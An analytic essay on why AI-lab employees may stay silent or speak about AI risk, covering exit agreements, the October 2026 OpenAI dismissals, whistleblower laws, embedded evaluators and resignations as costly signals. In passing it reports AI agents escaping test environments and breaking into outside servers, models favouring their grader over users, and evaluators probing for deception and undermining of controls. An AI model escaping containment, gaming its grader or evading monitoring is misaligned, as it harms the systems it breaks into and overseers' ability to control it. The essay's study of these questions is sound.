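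The argument from bad strategy has limits, because companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a warning that puts off investors may appeal to someone else. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers. A lab that talks openly about extinction may find it easier to hire researchers who worry about it, and those researchers are valuable. This motive doesn't require a deliberate scheme, and it would be strongest at a company whose leaders believed their own warnings.

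The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to keep out newcomers depends on what the proposed rules would do. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, puts its duties on large developers, so it would burden Anthropic and spare small competitors. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want the reverse. But Anthropic might still gain an advantage over large rivals if it already does most of what such a law requires. Its support for regulation could therefore reflect sincere worry, commercial interest, or both.

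### Telling selection from distortion

It can be hard to tell whether someone's interests changed their views, even when their statements from before and after are on record. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when OpenAI was worth tens of billions of dollars, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." This is the direction of change one would expect given his interests. But he had also spent eight years watching AI develop, and may have changed his mind for good reasons.

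Joe Carlsmith's case is clearer because he gave numbers before he changed employers. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and he later raised this to more than 10 percent. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025. If his estimate now fell while those of his former colleagues stayed the same, that would be some evidence that his new employer had influenced him, although he would also have learned things inside the company that they could not see. He showed his post about the move to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

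One person's case is weak evidence, so a study would need many people. A researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and track what both groups said about AI risk over the next few years. The two groups should start with similar views, so a later difference would suggest that the money had an effect. Coefficient would be hard to study this way because it finds most of its grantees itself. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals who apply, would be a better place to start. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI researchers.

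Anthropic's share offering allows a similar test among company employees. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone could compare what they say about AI risk before and after that second date, using employees at labs without a sale as a comparison group over the same months. If Anthropic's staff became more willing to discuss the danger once they had sold, that would suggest they had earlier been holding back rather than saying what they believed. But they would still own more than half of their shares, so a real effect might be too small to detect.

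## What AI companies let their staff say

Even after selling their shares, employees of frontier labs would still be bound by contracts that limit what they can disclose, and their managers could dismiss them for breaking the rules. The US constitution stops the government, but not private employers, from punishing most speech. In the threshold formula, most of these controls raise s, the immediate sanction for warning. Others keep employees from learning anything they would want to warn about.

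### Controls from hiring to departure

New employees promise to keep company information secret. A company can lawfully enforce this promise to protect its model designs, training methods and customers' data. It cannot stop staff from reporting suspected crimes to the authorities, and a 2016 US law lets them disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer for that purpose. An opinion is not a trade secret, so Evan Hubinger could publish his estimate of the chance of extinction. But the evidence behind such an estimate is often confidential, so an employee may be free to give an estimate of 10 percent but not to describe the test result that raised it from 5 percent.

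Confidentiality can also keep the public from hearing about warnings that employees give to their managers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Months earlier, according to a letter by 20 House Democrats that cited the New York Times, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the same letter (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of these lawmakers.

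Researchers who want to publish usually need approval from their employer, which owns the work and can lawfully refuse for almost any reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a chilling effect on research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company published. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But he also wrote that some constraints were reasonable, and that he had helped draft OpenAI's.

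Outsiders cannot count the papers that a company has blocked or that researchers never wrote. Companies do allow some unflattering results to be published. OpenAI, for example, let its staff work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, on a study showing that models can increasingly favour whatever their grader prefers over users' instructions as training goes on.

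Unvested equity is another restraint on what employees say. Technology companies typically hand over an employee's shares in instalments over about four years, and anyone who leaves or loses their job forfeits the rest. This arrangement is lawful and formally unrelated to speech. But suppose, for illustration, that an employee expects another $6 million over two years and thinks a public warning carries a 5 percent risk of dismissal. The warning would cost them $300,000 on average, even if nobody at the company ever mentioned the shares.

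Managers also decide who sees internal information. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff working on a model codenamed Strawberry had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Companies can lawfully impose such restrictions, which limit leaks. The restrictions also prevent warnings without any threats, because staff cannot warn about a worrying test result they have not seen. An anonymous survey would not detect this effect, since those staff have no hidden view to report.

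In California, where the largest labs have their headquarters, an employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason or none, except unlawful ones such as discrimination or retaliation for a protected report. Disputes therefore tend to be about the employer's real reason. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

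Two years earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* had reported other dismissals at the company. One of those researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Outsiders cannot tell who was right in either case, but other employees still have to judge how risky it would be to speak.

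### The exit agreements

Employers often pay departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. US law generally allows this if the agreement does not prevent reports to the authorities. OpenAI used a harsher version. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the agreement secret. People who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

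The agreement gave people 60 days to sign before they lost their equity units. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales where they could turn units into cash, so even someone who kept their units had reason to stay on good terms with the company. A court might have refused to enforce some of this, but an employee would have had to risk most of their savings to find out, so the threat could keep people quiet even if it was unenforceable.

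Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them, and that it would drop the term from its exit papers.

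While these agreements were in force, former employees who had signed could praise OpenAI but not criticise it, and listeners did not know the agreements existed. Anyone who took former employees' silence as approval did not know what they stood to lose by speaking. The agreements are not evidence of what those people would otherwise have said, and some probably had no complaints.

### The right to warn

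Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement terms of their exit agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The timing suggests the release may have helped them speak out, although OpenAI was also in the news because several safety researchers had left. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covered the letter alongside the fallout from the exit agreements.

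The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- The company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
- It would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

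The last of these is the most demanding for a company, because employees would judge for themselves whether the other channels had failed. An employee could misjudge this and reveal information valuable to a rival or a hostile government. The signatories accepted that people should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed. They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

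OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. That October it published a policy on how staff could raise concerns. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them. It later wrote into its safety policy that such terms would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. These changes largely meet the first request and partly meet the second. Neither company promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information.

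Members of Congress also took up the issue. In one letter, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether OpenAI did so itself. In another, to Altman, Warren and Trahan cited the insiders' warnings and reminded him that he had told the Senate that AI companies must meet safety requirements.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading the models' written reasoning, and was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on agreements between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped run the programme that produces safety cases, which are structured arguments that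 a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose them.

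Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), retelling a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives more detail about OpenAI's suspicions. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of passing on details of its model designs.

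In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being The Information's source and said its article had damaged their own work on industry-wide limits. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he believed that senior people supported his work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

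Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that it investigated how they handled information. The researchers also acknowledge that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders as part of their work and that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about what the researchers shared and whether they had permission. Disappearing messages don't settle the dispute, because they would help someone hide a leak but many people use them routinely for privacy, and neither side can use deleted messages as proof. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a rule in good faith while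 the rules are changing.

In either case, other employees could become afraid to speak. Suppose an employee loses 4 units for a false alarm, 1 for false reassurance and 10 for being dismissed, and expects no reward for warning. If they think that talking to an outside safety group about a danger carries a 2 percent risk of dismissal, their expected loss from dismissal, s, is 0.2, and they gain by speaking only if they put the probability of danger above a threshold of 0.84. If the October dismissals raise their estimate of that risk to 10 percent, s and the threshold both rise to 1, and they gain nothing by speaking even if they are certain of the danger.

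In this invented example, the employee's guess about their own risk matters most. If the three did break clear rules, OpenAI could reassure everyone else by explaining which ones. It may have told staff more than it told the public, since Forlini reports that it also sent an internal memo. But explaining a leak in detail can reveal more of what leaked, and an employer may hesitate to publish accusations against named people. Colleagues who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid saying even some things that are allowed. So far the evidence that this has happened is mostly the dismissed researchers' account of their former colleagues' fears, and the researchers have an interest in how people see the case.

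On 29 October the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

### When the danger breaks no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. The Right to Warn signatories objected that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. California has since passed SB 53, the first US law written for this situation, and other protections have followed or are on the way.

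| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it |
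| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No special protection for staff, who rely on the state's general whistleblower law | Under the general law, illegal acts or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, to regulators, Congress or managers |
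| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or authorities, and in some circumstances to the public |

SB 53 protects staff who warn of some dangers even when no law has been broken. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher who has seen a model help to design a pathogen might be protected, but one who thinks the whole industry is building systems faster than it can learn to control them would struggle to point to a specific danger, although this may be the more serious warning. Engineers outside the safety team may not be protected at all.

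Legal protection also depends on whom a researcher tells. METR, Greenblatt and newspapers are not public authorities, so SB 53 would not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for talking to any of them, even about a catastrophic danger. The European directive goes further by allowing some people to go public, for example when the public faces imminent danger, but it still requires a suspected breach of EU law.

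Ordinary safety regulation can narrow the gap indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows penalties if they don't follow them, so an employee who sees the company ignoring its framework has a breach to report. The RAISE Act will add a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). But companies may promise less if they can be penalised for breaking their promises.

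### Open critics and reasons for secrecy

Some current employees criticise the industry under their own names. Hubinger publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said about the labs. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. Nobody has cited signing it as a reason for the October dismissals. In February 2026 an OpenAI engineer wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing", though the post alluded to job losses rather than extinction.

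These cases show that labs do not silence everyone, but the people involved may not be typical employees. Hubinger leads a research team and works for a company whose chief executive also talks about catastrophe. The petitioners shared the risk among almost 400 people. All four people who were working at OpenAI when they signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. It is also safer for employees to say that AI in general is dangerous than to say that their own manager recently skipped a test.

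Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A published method for getting past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and stolen designs could help a less careful developer catch up. OpenAI had reason to fear espionage. Shortly before the dismissals, according to Free Press Journal, authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers themselves thought the article about Astra had done harm. These risks mean that a person who knows something alarming may be right not to publish the proof, but they don't justify forbidding employees to say that they are worried.

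### Evaluators with a right to publish

A company can keep information confidential and still allow scrutiny by letting outside evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Employees can then talk, with permission, to people outside management, and the evaluators do not depend on the company for salaries or shares.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, although METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal power to demand anything. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

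METR has been willing to criticise its host. That month it judged Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", though it thought the company was probably right to call the risk low. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much faster the company's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, especially for anyone who fears a race, but the public still has to trust METR for much of the result.

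OpenAI's arrangement is newer and narrower. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. After the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. OpenAI continued the work, and on 16 November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the model is released to the public in the meantime.

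OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine alignment or controls, whether their own or their successors'.

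Apollo also negotiated a right it calls "meta-transparency", which lets it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This helps readers interpret an evaluator's silence, because they can learn whether it found nothing or was unable to look. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

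## Resigning in order to speak as evidence of sincerity

Employees who want to say more than their company allows can resign. Resigning does not release them from their confidentiality agreements, but it removes the threat of dismissal. It may also make people more likely to believe them, because a warning seems more sincere when the speaker has given up a well-paid job to make it. An economic theory from the 1970s helps explain when that impression is right.

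### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might pay educated workers more even if education taught nothing useful. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 units to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1, because the less able find studying harder.

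Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, and each unit costs able workers 0.5 and less able workers 1. An able worker who studies nets 2 − 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less able worker who studies nets only 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, so they do better not studying. Only able workers get the education, so employers are right to pay more for it. If a unit cost everyone 0.5, everyone would study, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

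A resignation can be a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a belief because it costs too much for most people who lack the belief. Two lab employees with identical contracts lose the same money by leaving, so resignation can distinguish them only if they value what they gain differently. Suppose each would forfeit shares worth 5 units. One believes AI may kill everyone and values speaking freely at 7, because silence troubles their conscience and a warning might help. The other does not believe this but would enjoy the attention, which they value at 2. Only the believer resigns. If the other employee valued the attention at 6, both would resign, and listeners could not tell which one held the belief.

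Real employees vary more than this, so a resignation changes the odds without settling the matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone who warns about AI is sincere. Suppose also that 10 percent of sincere people would resign at such a cost, and 1 percent of insincere people. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person who resigns is sincere is

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

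Suppose sincere and insincere researchers are equally common, and 10 percent of the sincere and 1 percent of the insincere would resign in order to speak. The probability that someone who resigns is sincere is then 91 percent. If the prospect of fame would tempt 5 percent of the insincere to resign, that probability falls to 67 percent. With rates of 2 percent and 0.2 percent, it would still be 91 percent, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. A resignation can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even if very few sincere people would resign.

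Resigning in order to speak can be evidence that a researcher sincerely holds a belief, but it doesn't make the belief true. In 2011 some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping gave up jobs or savings because they sincerely but wrongly expected Judgement Day on 21 May.

Even certainty that a researcher is sincere may not change a listener's estimate of the danger much. If researchers are twice as likely to become alarmed when the danger is real as when it is not, a listener who had put the probability of danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 18 percent.

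### What each of them gave up

The table compares six researchers who left large AI companies. Listeners should judge each person's sacrifice by what they expected to lose when they left, which sometimes differs from what they actually lost.

| Researcher | Gave up | Kept | Gained | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | A job near the end of his career | Savings and reputation | Worldwide press attention | Freedom to discuss AI's dangers, including extinction |
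| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Vested shares, as he then expected | Those shares, as it turned out | Freedom to criticise, and later a large audience | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Leadership of a safety team | A career in alignment | A similar job at Anthropic | Safety had come second to products |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | A senior safety job | Any vested shares | About 1 million views | Several connected crises, and pressure to set values aside |
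| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | A research job | Any vested shares | An essay in the New York Times | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Unvested shares and, he said, a career in AI | Shares in OpenAI | More than 100 million views | The race to superintelligence |

Hinton was 75 and had sold a company to Google a decade earlier, so he probably did not miss the salary. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, so his departure is a poor example of a protest. Telling the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work was a greater sacrifice. Few people would express regret for the work that made them famous just to get attention they could have had anyway.

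Kokotajlo sent the clearest signal of the six. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He could have resigned, signed and kept the shares, so he was willing to lose them for the right to criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped the threat and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

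Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, to do much the same work. The move suggests he really did prefer Anthropic's approach to safety, since he could have stayed at OpenAI. But a researcher whom a rival is keen to hire does not give up much by leaving. His complaint was also about OpenAI's priorities, and someone could make that complaint without expecting AI to cause extinction.

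The two who left in February 2026 had other worries. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes Sharma's footnoted two-page letter, which went well beyond AI to "interconnected crises". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", which suggests he was not seeking fame. Hitzig objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot as they never had in a search engine or social network, and that advertising would give OpenAI strong reasons to break its own rules about how to treat users.

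Tech Brew grouped both with two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who left that week with friendly farewells. At least one of the four complained about something other than the danger of extinction and two did not complain, so the four departures can't all be counted as warnings about extinction.

### Coxon's thread

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, rather than safety. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. He had come across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control, while at school, so his interest in the danger began about ten years before he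 became famous.

He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also quotes his warning that these systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. Both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so his claim about hacking was less speculative than it would have been a year earlier.

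According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone, and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

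The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. His admission that he had seen no such compromise makes him a more credible witness, because someone who only wanted attention would have been tempted to hint at a scandal.

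Some of the people surest that Coxon is wrong take his sincerity for granted. Lambert, who all but rules out extinction, wrote that Coxon was "acting genuinely and with good intentions", and pointed to support from established researchers who knew him. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the atmosphere inside the labs. Even if Hamiel is right, a person whose colleagues have talked him into a false belief still holds it sincerely, so Coxon's resignation is good evidence of what he believes.

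### The price he paid and what he got for it

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. If he had stayed silent for two more months, he would have received shares in a company about to go public. Someone leaving a job for other reasons can add a warning on the way out without losing much. But a person who was merely bored or unhappy would probably have waited for the shares, so the timing is more informative than the resignation itself.

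The length of his stay is disputed. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he joined only in July and notes that critics put his time there at six weeks. If so, he was at least four months from his first shares, and an unhappy employee would have had less reason to stay.

He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to the charge that he was advertising Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, which could rise if frightening talk makes AI companies seem more valuable. But it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote the stock, because he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and raised the idea of banning its main activity.

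Giving up the Anthropic shares also made his warning more persuasive, and journalists put the sacrifice in their headlines. In Spence's signaling model, able workers likewise recover what they spend on education through higher wages, so a signal can be rewarded and still be reliable, as long as the reward is too small to tempt the people it is meant to exclude into sending it.

The reward was certainly large. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he posted. By 13 September, according to paddo, his first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. (Views are not people, since one person can account for several.)

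Coxon's sincerity should be judged by the fame he could have expected when he decided to resign. The best precedents were Leike's 6 million views and Sharma's 1 million, so the lower figure for temptation in the Bayes example, 1 percent, probably suits him better than 5 percent. The next researcher to resign with a warning will know what happened to Coxon, so listeners should give that person less credit for the same sacrifice, even if he or she is equally sincere.

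### The effect in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were already working on a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development before Coxon posted.

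Leaders in Congress did much less. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

The hope of changing the law is also a reward, but it appeals mainly to people who believe what they say. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have little reason to want a kill-switch law. The prospect of fame attracts both sincere and insincere people, but the prospect of influence can lead more sincere people to resign and speak without attracting many insincere ones, which makes resigning stronger evidence of sincerity.

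One senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. That risk keeps many researchers quiet. But the lawmaker would criticize Coxon only anonymously, and supported the select committee, saying it would save their own staff the work of learning about AI. In Congress that week, the doubters may have had more reason to keep quiet than those raising the alarm.

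### Did colleagues reveal a hidden view?

Several people still working at the two companies publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote, in the reply that gave his estimate of above 10 percent, that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that his reply drew another 41 million views. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years, and he and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account broadly accurate. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said on CNN on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

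Amodei's agreement was narrower than it seemed. paddo compared Coxon's thread with an essay Amodei had published the day before and found that they agreed on the problem but not on the solution. Coxon wanted to consider banning more capable models, while Amodei wrote that setting a slower pace did not mean halting training.

paddo also thinks these replies explain why the thread spread so far. Earlier resignations had met with silence from the company, and this time senior staff confirmed the story. That is a different explanation from Lambert's, which is that the public had become readier to listen. The two are hard to separate because Hubinger replied within hours, while the first post was still spreading.

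Coxon wrote that executives above him "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". If so, they are being reticent in the sense used here. But this is one person's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check, and executives may have as much reason to sound worried in front of staff as to sound calm in front of a journalist. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that a sense of doom attracts talented people to the company and gives them a purpose.

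The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the whole response a preference cascade, and paddo agreed. That description is right only if the people who spoke up had been hiding their views, and Hubinger had not. Newton, drawing on the Washington Post, points out that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years, and quotes a 2022 talk in which he guessed that an AI able to kill people would do it: "it just murders us". Amodei had already given his 25 percent estimate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom paddo lists among those who backed Coxon, had published an essay about the same dangers before Coxon posted anything.

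The simpler reading, then, is that the best-known people repeated in September 2026 what they had long been saying, and that far more people heard them. A cascade may still have occurred among less prominent staff. paddo mentions two members of OpenAI's safety staff who wrote, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. They fit Timur Kuran's theory if they had believed this for years without daring to say it, but not if the summer's break-outs had changed their minds. Someone could test for a cascade by collecting every supportive post that lab employees wrote that week and searching for earlier statements by the same people. In a cascade, many of them would be speaking up for the first time, and most of those would already have held the view.

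"Bandwagoning" may describe politicians better than researchers. Lambert suspected that many politicians were "bandwagoning on a rising issue", and Kuran expected latecomers to do this whatever they privately thought.

### Who helped with the launch

Critics soon noticed that the resignation had been planned. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of its posting, according to paddo. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert saw this as opportunism rather than a mass political campaign, and paddo called it an ordinary press embargo of the kind anyone leaving with a message would arrange.

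A more damaging allegation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a media company that covers technology and politics. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), a copy of its announcement posted by a user of the Free Republic forum, attributes the story to "familiar sources". They said DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety advocates as clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon going public. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. The announcement names none of the sources and includes no reply from Coxon or the firm.

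Both Coxon and the sources could be telling the truth if he denied having help in the first days and accepted it after hundreds of journalists had called, but the announcement does not give the dates. The claim about Soares implies that someone at the firm knew what was coming, but Soares or another advocate could have told them without Coxon hiring anyone.

If the sources are right that Coxon had professional help from the start, he had better grounds to expect a large audience, which moves him some way from the 91 percent case towards the 67 percent one. He would still have given up the shares, though, and a person who truly expects extinction has good reason to want a good publicist. If he also lied about the help, listeners should trust him less on matters where they have only his word, such as what executives say in private. The lie would be weaker evidence about his main belief, since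 people who want a warning taken seriously have a motive to look independent whether or not they believe it.

Hubinger's estimate, and the records of what he said in earlier years, would be the same whoever booked Coxon's interviews.

### Those who stay

Most lab employees have not resigned, but this may be only weak evidence that they are not very worried. The Bayes example can also be applied to people who stay. Suppose half of a lab's staff are seriously worried, and that in a given year 10 percent of the worried and 1 percent of the others resign. Among those still there at the end of the year, 48 percent are worried. Learning that a particular person has stayed should therefore lower a listener's estimate of the probability that they are worried only from 50 percent to 48 percent.

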